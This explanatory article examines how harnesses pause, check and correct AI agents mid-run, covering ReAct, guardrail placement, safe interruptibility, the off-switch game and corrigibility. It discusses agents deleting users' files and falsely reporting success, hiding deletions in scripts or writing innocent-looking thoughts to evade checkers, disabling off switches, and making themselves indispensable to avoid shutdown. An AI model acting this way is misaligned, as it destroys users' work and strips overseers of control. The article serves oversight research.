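# Pausing and correcting AI agents in the middle of their reasoning

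## The agent loop and the points where it can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line, and reading what they return. Most agents write some reasoning before each step, so software can pause the run once the agent has written what it is about to do, compare the plan with a policy (the written or coded rules for the agent's conduct) and change the plan before the agent acts on it. There is no standard system for this, and the existing designs go by many names. "Reason-observe-adjust loop" is a descriptive label for all of them.

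### Thought, action, observation

A language model only produces text, so a surrounding program, the harness, has to open files or send emails for it. As Zhong, Liao and colleagues explain in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the model receives descriptions of the available tools and requests one by writing a structured tool call. The harness executes the call and returns the result to the model, which can then request another. A session may include hundreds of these rounds. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which adapts the loop from coding software to robots, expresses it in a few lines of code: gather the context (all the text the model will read), let the model pick an action, execute it, append the result, and repeat. The task ends when the model replies without a tool call.

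The model only requests actions and the harness executes them, so each action is just text until the harness runs it. Any check meant to prevent harm has to happen before then.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, write a whole run, or trajectory, like this:

τ = {I, (T₀, A₀, O₀), (T₁, A₁, O₁), …, (Tₙ, Aₙ, Oₙ)}

Here I is the user's instruction. Tᵢ is the thought at step i, the text in which the agent decides what to do next. Aᵢ is the action, which consists of a tool and its input, and Oᵢ is the resulting observation.

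The triple goes back to ReAct, a method for prompting language models that Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). Until then, researchers had mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. Chain-of-thought prompting had a model reason step by step without looking anything up, while action-only agents issued commands without writing down their reasons. Formally, ReAct only adds ℒ, the space of all language, to the set 𝒜 of actions open to an agent, so that the agent chooses from 𝒜 ∪ ℒ. Anything it chooses from ℒ is a thought, which has no effect on the environment and brings back no observation. The thought is added to the context, which goes from c to (c, thought), and the agent uses this longer context to choose its next move.

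With PaLM-540B, a Google model given only a few worked examples, this helped considerably on tasks that take many actions. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the best ReAct prompt solved 71% of the games, against 45% for the best prompt without the thoughts. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the success rates were 40% and 30%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions requiring facts from several Wikipedia passages, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning without lookups (27.4% against 29.4%). Yao and colleagues labelled 200 HotpotQA runs by hand to find out why. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of pure reasoning and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including repeating the same thought and action.

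*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for these gains. In its experiments, the performance came from the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the test problems, and interleaving thoughts with actions contributed nothing. This finding matters less for checking an agent than for improving ReAct's planning, because checking requires only that a thought come before the action and that the action depend on it. The loop guarantees that the thought comes first, but experiments are needed to establish whether the action depends on it.

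Developers still build on ReAct. *AgentScope 1.0* (2025), a toolkit for making agents, adopts it as its main architecture and adds a function for handling interruptions. OPENDEV, the coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), has a separate thinking phase before each action because its developers judged that plain ReAct tends to act too early. This phase also gives a checker a clearer point at which to check the agent's reasoning before it acts.

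### Why earlier text steers later text

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything already in the context. For a context c and a continuation x₁ … xₙ,

P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) · P(x₂ | c, x₁) · … · P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The model has no memory of its intentions apart from the text in its context. It reuses internal activations from one token to the next, but those are computed from the same text. Once the context contains the words "old project folders can go", the model is more likely to issue a delete command and less likely to ask the user a question. Replacing that sentence changes these probabilities, whether the model or someone else wrote the replacement.

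Yao and colleagues gave an early demonstration of correcting an agent by editing its thoughts. In one ALFWorld run, the agent failed because it had written a false statement about its surroundings into a thought. When a person deleted that sentence and added some hints to a later thought, the agent finished the task. The researchers chose to show this single example, so it establishes that editing thoughts can make a failing run succeed, but not how often it does.

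Reasoning models take the same principle much further. Their developers train them to write a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. A trace can run to many pages and include plans, doubts and reversals, while a ReAct thought may be one sentence. In an agent built on such a model, the trace can serve as the thought. Where a model gives no separate thought, Jiang and colleagues summarise its trace and use the summary as Tᵢ.

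The trace can also be edited partway through. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) cuts a trace off, inserts an update, and lets the model continue from there. One version writes the update into the trace in the model's own voice, while another ends the reasoning and delivers the update as a user message.

An agent's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the ReAct loop is a pattern of interaction and does not establish that the text faithfully explains the computation behind an action. A thought can influence the next action but leave out other things that influenced it.

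### An agent asked to free disk space

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a nearly full laptop. The instruction (I) is harmless, and so is the first step. The agent writes that it should find out what is using the space (T₀), runs a command that lists folder sizes (A₀), and reads that a download cache holds 12 gigabytes and a folder of old projects holds 40 (O₀).

The agent then writes "old project folders can go" (T₁) and issues a command that deletes them (A₁). The command succeeds and prints nothing (O₁). The agent reports that it has freed 40 gigabytes. The folders held the only copy of work the user still needs, and a command-line deletion usually bypasses the recycle bin.

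The example is invented, but its elements appear in published research. Jiang and colleagues illustrate their work with an agent that deletes important user files after a benign instruction. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) groups the wording changes that lead computer-using agents to cause damage on harmless tasks. In one cluster of 100 changes (22.9% of the total), the requests ask for a "clean" or "tidy" result, some also mention a shortage of space, and the resulting harm is destructive deletion.

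Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, and examined the 207 with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Deletion made up 39% of the operations in those 207 reports. Where the report showed whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. In one case, a user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. These shares give a fair picture of what such failures look like but little indication of how often they happen, because people post about disasters more readily than about near misses.

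In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on afterward as if nothing had happened. The loop is supposed to prevent this. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes how an observation that contradicts the agent's expectation can feed into the next thought and redirect the run without outside help. This works well for a failed search but badly for a deletion, because the files are already gone when the observation arrives, and the blank line returned by a successful command doesn't contradict the agent's expectation.

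If the same run includes a pause, the agent writes T₁ as before, but the harness then holds the run while a checker (a rule, a classifier, another model or a person) compares the thought with the policy. The policy allows the agent to delete only what the computer can download or rebuild, unless the user has named the item. The thought violates this policy, so the checker replaces it with "old project folders may hold work the user needs; clear the download cache and ask about the rest". The agent generates a new action from the new thought. It empties the cache, which frees 12 gigabytes, and gives the user a list of the large folders to decide on.

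Instead of rewriting the thought, the checker could have refused the command or sent the agent a message. These three ways of correcting an agent differ in the resources they need and in how well they work.

### Where a check can sit

**During the reasoning.** A checker can read the trace while the model is still writing it. The plan is unfinished, so an intervention can prevent the decision to delete as well as the deletion itself. But unfinished reasoning contains many ideas that the model will drop by itself. The model may propose deleting the folders and reject the idea two lines later, in which case a checker that reacted to the proposal would have interrupted a run that was going fine.

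**Between thought and action.** This is the last point at which the project folders still exist, and most of the designs place their checks here. A checker can read the agent's thought, as in Jiang and colleagues' system, or the tool call that follows. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) intercepts each proposed call with its arguments and the current plan, then passes it, blocks it or returns corrective feedback. If the agent uses up its retries without fixing the problem, the guardrail permanently blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the full history.

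A call can be well formed and still be wrong to execute. The text of the disk-space command, for example, doesn't show whether a backup exists. Similarly, whether a refund is allowed may depend on the state of the database, earlier actions or a prior authorisation. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system for agents that issue refunds or change customers' accounts, therefore checks the change a call would make against rules written in Lean, a programming language that supports machine-checked proofs. When it denies a call, it returns feedback that the model can use to correct the call.

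Checks at this point are already in wide use. Anthropic launched an "auto mode" for its coding agent Claude Code on March 24, 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). A separate classifier reviews each action before it runs. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that the mode would become the default on most of its paid plans. Safe actions go ahead, and when the check blocks a risky one, the agent looks for another route. This is convenient for the user but a little worrying, since the other route might cause the same harm.

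A check on the **tool's result** runs after the action, so it can protect only later steps, but it is still useful. Anthropic says the same auto mode scans file contents, web pages and other tool outputs before the agent reads them, and adds a warning when the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent's behaviour. In the disk-space run, a check on O₀ could detect that someone edited the "old" projects yesterday and warn the agent before it writes T₁. A check on O₁ could stop a second deletion, or start a restore if a backup exists.

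How much damage a late check can undo depends on the environment. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user commits them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. With such a filesystem, the user could still reject the deletion in the example after it had run.

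Some harm shows only across many steps. An agent that removes one folder at a time may never issue a command that looks alarming. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that long-running models have more opportunities to take unwanted actions because they are persistent. In response, OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm was false. The supervisor in *Yunque DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) also watches the trajectory, but it checks whether an agent keeps failing or repeating itself. If so, the supervisor interrupts the agent, has it diagnose the cause, and makes it produce a new plan.

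**After the run.** *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) runs its check just before the agent's final reply, because checking after every call would add up to a noticeable delay. The checker sees the tool calls and results behind the reply and can withhold it. That may keep a leaked password or a false report of success from reaching the user, but it can't restore the deleted folders. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists debugging, audit and recovery as uses for inspecting the logs later. An investigator can work out whether the failure came from the evidence, the tool, the agent's memory or its reasoning, and can repair the system before another user makes the same request.

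### What a pause has to achieve

Once a mistaken thought such as "old project folders can go" is caught in time, the agent still has to stop and then continue from the corrected thought. The theory of interruptibility also requires that the agent gain nothing by preventing the interruption.

One check is whether the agent still does its job after being corrected. An agent that was asked to free disk space but deletes nothing has kept the files safe and failed the user. There is some reason to worry about this. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web-browsing agents built on six strong models by changing their instructions partway through a task. Even capable agents often kept relying on assumptions that the change had made obsolete.

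The correction may not hold when the agent has reason to avoid it. If training rewards the agent for every gigabyte freed, deleting the 40 gigabytes in the project folders brings a larger reward than deleting the 12 in the cache. The agent might learn to write an innocent-looking thought and delete the folders anyway.

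## What it means for an agent to be interruptible

Researchers use "interruptible" for at least four properties, and an agent can have some without the others. The disk-space agent, which was about to delete the user's old project folders when the harness paused it, can illustrate each one.

### Four properties under one name

The most basic property is that the system can pause and resume the agent. This depends mainly on the harness, which can hold the deletion command for a second or a weekend and continue from the saved context. Pausing is harder once a command is running. If the agent is moving the project folders to an external drive, a pause halfway leaves some files on each disk. A script that the agent started in the background may also keep deleting files while the agent is paused. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes the same difficulty with an agent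 that is constructing a building when the shutdown signal arrives. Halting the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the half-finished structure would keep parts of the agent running for hours or days.

Past interruptions also must not distort what an interruptible agent learns. Suppose the developer keeps training the disk-space agent on its own runs, and the agent receives less reward whenever the checker stops it near a large folder. It may learn to leave all large folders alone, including those the user has asked it to empty. The harness can still pause and resume this agent, but the agent has learned something nobody intended because of the pauses.

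Interruptibility can also mean that an agent has no incentive to prevent interruption. If the disk-space agent's score depends on gigabytes freed, it does have this incentive, and it could hide the delete command inside a harmless-looking script. This can happen even if nobody has ever interrupted the agent, and interruptions have therefore not distorted its training. The agent only has to work out that getting past the checker would raise its score.

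Finally, the agent should work competently after the interruption. The disk-space agent should clear the download cache and ask about the folders, rather than start the whole task again or report the job as finished. An agent can accept every pause and still make either mistake, or it can recover well from each pause and then change the harness's settings to avoid the next one. Competence after an interruption has to be tested by experiment, whereas undistorted learning and the incentive to prevent interruption both have a mathematical theory.

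### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies reinforcement learning agents, which adjust their behaviour by trial and error to collect more reward. Its example is a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1, because carrying is more important. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and brings it inside, so it gets no reward.

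If each trip is a separate task, going outside is worth 1 without interruptions. With interruptions, it earns 1 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 0.5. That is less than the 0.6 the robot earns by sorting boxes inside, so it learns to stay there, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry.

Orseau and Armstrong's first step is to stop treating the interruption as an event in the environment. Instead, the system takes over the robot's behaviour for a while, so that the robot appears to have chosen to stop. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

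- I(h), a number between 0 and 1 that expresses whether to interrupt after the history h, for example because the robot is near a cliff or an operator has sent a signal;
- θₜ, a number between 0 and 1 that limits how likely the interruption is to take effect at time t;
- πᴵᴺᵀ, the decision rule that controls the robot during the interruption, such as "stop moving".

If π is the learned policy (the agent's own decision rule), the probability that the agent takes action a becomes

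INT(π)(a | h) = θₜ I(h) πᴵᴺᵀ(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a | h).

So if I(h) = 1 and θₜ = 0.9, the imposed rule controls the agent 90% of the time.

The limit θₜ exists because an agent that is always interrupted at the same point never finds out what lies beyond it. Letting some interruptions fail gives the agent room to explore, and θₜ then has to rise towards 1. The drawback is that the stop button sometimes does nothing, which is an odd property for a safety device. One schedule that works in the proofs is θₜ = 1 − c′/log t, where c′ is a constant greater than 0 and at most 1. With c′ = 1 and natural logarithms, the button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller c′ lowers the failure rate, but not to zero.

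A learned policy π is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and πᴵᴺᵀ, some sequence θₜ rising to 1 makes the following gap vanish over time:

V(π\* after hₜ) − V(π after hₜ) → 0.

Here hₜ is the agent's actual history, including interruptions. V is the expected future reward if the interruptions stop at that point, with later rewards counting for less, and π\* is the best decision rule for the original task. The definition allows past interruptions to slow the agent's learning, but not to make its behaviour worse in the long run. A weaker version requires only that the average gap shrink to zero.

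Whether an algorithm meets the definition depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate for that step towards a target. If the step earned reward r and led to state s′, the targets are

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), taken over all actions a′

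Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

The factor γ discounts later rewards. It can be 1 in the warehouse example because each trip is short. The robot gets no reward for going outside, so r = 0. Once outside, it can carry a box, which has a value of 1, or stop, which has a value of 0.

Q-learning always uses the value of the best next action, even on rainy days when the system forces the robot to stop. Its target for going outside is always 0 + 1 = 1, which is more than the 0.6 for staying inside, so the robot keeps going out. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually took next, so its target is 1 on dry days and 0 on rainy ones. Its estimate settles around 0.5, and the robot stays inside.

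Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change. When the system has forced an action, the update instead uses an action drawn from the robot's own learned policy. A robot that has learned to carry boxes would nearly always draw "carry", so the estimate returns to about 1. They call this version Safe Sarsa and prove that it is safely interruptible, as Q-learning already is.

Both results depend on how the system records the interruption. If the record shows that the robot chose to carry a box and received 0, the value of carrying falls to 0.5, and even Q-learning stays inside. The proofs also require a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other and tries every action in every state infinitely often. A laptop holding the only copy of someone's work doesn't meet these conditions, because a deleted folder may be unrecoverable. For a wider class of environments,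 Orseau and Armstrong prove the weaker version of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that no real computer could run. They offer it as a counterexample to the worry that a sufficiently capable agent must resist shutdown.

These agents accept interruption because they don't take it into account. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls this approach "ignorance". Q-learning behaves as if it will always act optimally in future, so it disregards the possibility that someone will change its software. Such an agent has no reason to prevent a pause or to prepare for one. Orseau and Armstrong would like an agent that gets switched off every night at 2 a.m. to leave its work in good order beforehand, and they suspect that this needs a completely different solution.

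Applying this theory to a checker raises a more serious problem. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is correct and that the interruptions are a nuisance from outside the task, so the agent should learn to ignore them. That is reasonable for the robot in the rain. In the disk-space example, however, the reward for gigabytes freed is wrong and the checker is there to make up for it, so the agent should learn from being stopped. A safely interruptible learner would still value the 40-gigabyte deletion of people's work above the 12-gigabyte cache, however often the checker stopped it, because it learns what would be best if the checker were gone.

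### The off-switch game

An agent can also work out in advance that a pause would interfere with its goal. The usual argument for expecting this is that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent stays switched on. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines this argument with a model of one human and one robot. The robot moves first and can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

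The result rests on several premises. The robot's only objective is to get the human what she wants, so being switched off counts as 0, not as a loss. The robot is uncertain what she wants, because people can't write down their preferences completely. The proposed action has some value to her, U, and her choice depends on it. If she is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The robot knows how she chooses, so her choice is evidence about U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the set-up as a game of incomplete information, in which U is drawn at random at the start and only the human learns its value.

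Apply this to the project folders. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that the user has finished with them, in which case deleting them is worth +10 to her. There is a 0.4 probability that they hold work she needs, in which case deletion is worth −12. The robot's options then have these expected values:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for a human who makes no errors: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

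Waiting beats acting by 4.8, which is the expected loss that the human's refusal prevents (0.4 × 12). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this advantage is never negative when the human is rational. It is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability both to U being positive and to U being negative. The human's decision gives the robot free information, which can't make a good decision-maker worse off on average.

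Waiting is better even when the robot is fairly confident. If the probability that the user has finished with the folders rises to 0.95, acting is worth 8.9 and waiting is worth 9.5, so the advantage of waiting shrinks to 0.6.

This result relies heavily on the assumption that the human's choice depends on U. If the switch were instead pressed at random half the time, waiting would be worth half of 1.2, or 0.6, and the robot would do better by disabling the switch and acting. An agent has the same reason to bypass a checker that blocks actions arbitrarily.

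### Human error and misplaced certainty

Real people make mistakes. Let the human choose wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is now worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 12 × e = 6 − 10.8e.

This exceeds the 1.2 from acting only if e is below 4.8/10.8, or about 44%, so in this example the human can be wrong quite often and still be worth asking. The tolerance depends on how uncertain the robot is. For the more confident robot, which assigns a probability of 0.95 to the deletion being welcome, waiting is worse than acting once the human errs more than about 6% of the time.

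A fixed error rate is a crude model, since it treats the person as sometimes deliberately picking the worse option. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises an earlier analysis for modelling irrational people as minimising their own utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a "noisily rational" human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more noise. At β = 5, she would wrongly refuse the good deletion about 12% of the time and wrongly allow the bad one about 8% of the time. Waiting would be worth about 4.9, still far more than acting.

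Sometimes a robot shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows fairly well what it has to do and the toddler doesn't. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues more generally that a robot that infers the human's preferences from her orders and acts on its best estimate serves her at least as well as one that follows every order. If she is not perfectly rational, it can serve her better by sometimes disobeying.

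That proof assumes that the robot has the right model of the human. Milli and colleagues also find that a robot disobeys more than it should if its model leaves out something the human cares about, and becomes more obedient if its model adds irrelevant features. They conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience for now. This seems right for the disk-space agent too, because wrongly deleting a folder may destroy a year of the user's work, which is worse than wasting some space by keeping it.

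An agent that is certain of its goal poses a harder problem. If the robot is sure that deletion is worth +10, acting yields 10 and waiting yields 10 × (1 − e), where e is the chance of human error. Any chance of error makes waiting the worse choice. If the human never errs, the robot is indifferent between acting and waiting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that designers should give a system an accurate amount of uncertainty. Too little makes it hard to correct, and too much makes it useless because it can't tell which actions are worth proposing. They also point out that knowing someone's preferences doesn't mean knowing all the facts. The disk-space agent might be certain that the user hates losing work but not know whether these folders have a backup, so it would have good reason to ask.

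Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replies that the certainty may itself come from a programming error. His robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. In 10% of cases the programmers have made a sign error, so the robot calculates 2 + 52θ and prefers the risky action whatever θ is. The human's instructions can't change this, because the robot uses them only to learn θ. In the 5% of cases with both the error and θ = 1, the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected result. The expected result is therefore negative, since no outcome is worth more than 2.

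Adding a shutdown option makes no difference, because the faulty robot calculates that obeying would be a mistake. Hard-coding the shutdown raises the expected value the human can get to 0.9. But if the robot can take a path that avoids the button, the faulty version takes it and the expected value is negative again.

A pause that the harness enforces is a hard-coded shutdown, so it works even on an agent that is confidently wrong. It stops working if the agent finds a way to act outside the harness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their model, which assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, gather the information itself, and then decide whether the action is a good idea.

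### Corrigibility asks for more

Soares and colleagues define corrigibility much more broadly than interruptibility. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It also preserves its programmers' ability to correct it, which includes making sure that any agents it creates are corrigible too.

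Suppose the disk-space agent's checker crashes during a run. An agent that merely has no incentive to prevent interruption could carry on, since it did nothing to cause the crash, but a corrigible agent would tell the user. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, said Orseau and Armstrong's interruptibility formalises one part of corrigibility. Orseau and Armstrong's agents are indifferent to people intervening in their everyday behaviour, whereas earlier work, as MIRI noted, dealt with indifference to people changing an agent's goals.

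Soares and colleagues show why even shutdown is difficult to specify. Let Uₙ be the agent's normal goal and Uₛ a goal that rewards shutting down once someone has pressed the button. If shutting down pays too little, the agent has a reason to prevent the press. If it pays too much, the agent has a reason to cause the press, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose. "Utility indifference" tries to balance the two with a correction that depends on the agent's earlier action a₁:

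U = Uₙ if nobody presses the button, and Uₛ + f(a₁) if somebody does,

where f(a₁) = E[Uₙ | no press; a₁] − E[Uₛ | press; a₁].

The agent now expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't accept a lower Uₙ to change the chance of a press. But it also won't give up any utility to keep the button useful. If it writes control software for heavy machinery, it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines respond to a shutdown command. The disk-space agent could likewise launch a deletion script that keeps running through the pause, because a script without a stop function is quicker to write.

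The correction can even give the agent an incentive to press the button. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. Now suppose it can build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The formula calculates the value of this plan assuming the button stays unpressed, which happens only when the coin lands heads. The plan is therefore worth 10, so the agent builds the arm.

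Obedience alone isn't enough for human control either. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) adds two conditions. The agent must ensure that the human is vigilant, meaning that she asks for shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping. It must also be cautious, meaning that shutting it down never leaves her worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline. Without caution, an agent can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If the disk-space agent has moved the only copy of the projects into temporary storage that vanishes when the agent stops, the user will sensibly let it continue, even though it would obey a stop command.

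In 2023 Carey and Everitt judged that no existing algorithm reliably gave systems an incentive to accept correction, even across plausible toy examples. Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, claims to give the first complete formal solution to the off-switch game. His agent has five separate objectives: deferring to the human, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. He weights them so far apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a violation of the others. He also proves that the chance of a violation stays bounded when the agent has learned these objectives imperfectly.

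The drawback of this guarantee is that the deference objective penalises any action the agent takes without waiting for approval. If the objective were applied literally, the disk-space agent would have to ask before it even listed the folder sizes. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and net benefit to the human are independent in general, so an agent can be perfectly responsive to correction and still do more harm than good. He says that the framework is not a turn-key solution for current language models.

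### Language models with fixed weights

A deployed language model usually keeps the same weights throughout a task. An interruption during the run therefore can't change what the model has learned or cause the distortion that affects Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong similarly observe that a developer could train one of their agents until it behaves optimally and only then add interruptions, and the agent would be safely interruptible. The difficulty arises when an agent is interrupted while it is still learning.

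This gives limited reassurance. The theorem is about an optimal decision rule, and no language model is optimal at tidying a laptop, so the proof doesn't establish how well the model will behave after a pause. The model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed, because a refused command becomes part of its context. After two refusals, the agent may try to delete the folders with a script instead. The comparison between Q-learning and Sarsa doesn't cover this kind of adaptation to interruption within a single run.

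The form of the correction may matter. Orseau and Armstrong make an interruption look like the agent's own choice. Silently rewriting one of the agent's thoughts has a similar effect, because the context then contains a changed plan and no refusal. A corrective prompt instead shows the agent that the interruption came from outside.

The off-switch game doesn't transfer directly either, since a language model has no explicit probability distribution over what the user wants. But it does suggest checking how the agent interprets a blocked action. An agent that treats a blocked deletion as evidence that the user values the folders has just as much reason not to delete them with a script, while an agent that treats the block as an obstacle will see the script as a solution.

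If the developer later uses the runs for training, the problem of distorted learning returns. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which make the text in high-scoring runs more likely. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether policy-search algorithms, the family that includes these methods, can easily be made safely interruptible. In their basic form, policy-gradient methods resemble Sarsa more than Q-learning in this respect, because they learn from what actually happened in the run. If the checker's interventions lower the score, the training can discourage whatever came before them, including useful work.

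Discarding the interrupted runs isn't a safe remedy, as Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote. Suppose an agent sets out to delete the project folders in ten runs. The checker catches eight and redirects them to the cache, freeing 12 gigabytes each, but misses two, which free 40 gigabytes each. If the developer discards the eight and rewards gigabytes freed, the only deletion plans left in the training data are the two the checker missed, which average 40 gigabytes. Training then reinforces the kind of thought that got past the checker.

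Keeping all ten runs doesn't solve this. If the agent's original thought is credited with whatever the run achieved, planning a deletion is credited with an average of 17.6 gigabytes, and planning to clear the cache with 12. The developer could instead train the agent to write the corrected thought, or penalise the original one. But a penalty that depends on the checker's verdict favours any thought the checker accepts, even if the agent hasn't given up the deletion.

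## Where to check, how to correct, and what it costs

A loop that corrects an agent midway has a trigger that starts the pause, a check that compares the agent's plan with the policy, a correction, and a way for the agent to resume. In the disk-space run, the pause started when the agent finished a thought, and the agent resumed by generating a new command from the corrected thought.

Developers can choose when to pause the agent separately from where it resumes. The harness can pause the agent before every action, at fixed intervals, or only when something looks wrong. After the correction, the agent can continue from the same step, go back several steps, or start again. Developers also have to decide whether to keep the rejected plan in the context, where it can influence every later step.

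### Five corrections for one deletion

Suppose the harness pauses the agent just after it has written "old project folders can go" and requested the delete command.

The simplest correction is to stop the run. The harness doesn't need to determine what the agent should have done instead, and the folders aren't deleted. But the disk is still full, and the user has to start again.

The harness can also hold the command until the user decides whether to run it. She may know things that aren't on the computer, such as her plan to return to one of the projects in spring. But reviewing the command takes up her time, and if the request arrives at midnight, the agent may sit idle until morning.

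Undoing and retrying means restoring a saved state, including the files where possible, and letting the agent try again. It is most useful when the mistake is found only after the command has run. But if nothing else changes, the agent draws its next thought from the same probabilities as before and may well pick the same folders.

A corrective prompt is a message to the agent about what is wrong, such as "These folders may hold the only copy of the user's work. Clear the cache and ask about the rest." The original thought stays in the context, followed by the objection, so the agent can apply the same reason to the next folder it finds, although it can also ignore the message.

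Jiang and colleagues' system rewrites the thought, replacing the bad plan with a better one. This leaves no objection in the context for the agent to argue with, but also no instruction to stay away from the folders, so the agent can return to them in a later thought.

Stopping the run or holding the command protects the folders while the pause lasts. A corrective prompt or a rewritten thought only makes a different command more likely, because the agent still has to generate that command. A well-designed harness therefore discards the original command and checks the new one too.

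### What the checker compares the plan with

The simplest form of policy is a coded rule, such as "refuse any command that deletes files outside the cache". It gives the same result every time, and a person can read it, but it matches the wording of a command and may miss the effect. Claude Code users can write rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete the project folders as easily as a delete command can.

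A developer can instead write principles in ordinary language ("don't delete work the user may need") and have a language model apply them. The model can recognise a deletion inside a script that no rule anticipated. But it is slower, may judge the same case inconsistently, and can be misled by the text it reads.

A trained classifier learns the distinction from labelled examples and returns a score, which the harness compares with a threshold. It usually takes less compute to run than a large model, but its policy is hard to inspect, and changing it may require new examples and more training. Developers can combine these forms. In Claude Code's auto mode, the user's permission rules still run before the classifier, except for some very broad allow-rules.

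None of these forms reliably gives both a verdict and the reasoning that produced it. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues try to provide both using deontic logic, the logic of what an agent must, may and must not do. Their architecture, GRACE, divides each decision among modules. A Moral Module works out which types of action are permissible in the current situation. A Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, picks the most effective concrete action of a permissible type. A Guard then enforces the limits.

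The developer doesn't have to write every norm in advance, because a Moral Advisor (a person or a committee) reviews cases and returns corrections. Each correction has the form (a, φ, P), which means that the agent did a, it should have done something of type φ, and the reason is P. For the disk-space agent, a would be the delete command, φ "ask before removing irreplaceable work", and P the fact that no other copy exists. The system adds the reason to its theory of what is permissible and can apply it to similar cases.

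The hard part is deciding which description fits a concrete command. Deleting a folder counts as tidying up if there is a backup and as destroying irreplaceable work if there isn't. The logic gives the right answer only if the system has first classified the command correctly, and Jahn and colleagues call this step the central challenge. GRACE is still a proposal. They illustrate it with an imagined AI therapist and leave its empirical evaluation to future work, though they point to two separate proof-of-concept implementations, one of which uses language models.

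### More answers than allow and deny

Access-control software usually either allows a request or denies it. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that agents require more options than these two. In this design, a "reasoning plane" decides what may happen, and four other planes enforce the decision across the network, identities and permissions, the machine, and the data. The reasoning plane has six ways to interrupt. It can intervene when the agent forms a plan, retrieves information, chooses a tool, fills in the tool's arguments, commits the action or receives the result, and when the system seals the audit record.

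| Interruption | What it does | On the disk-space agent |
|---|---|---|
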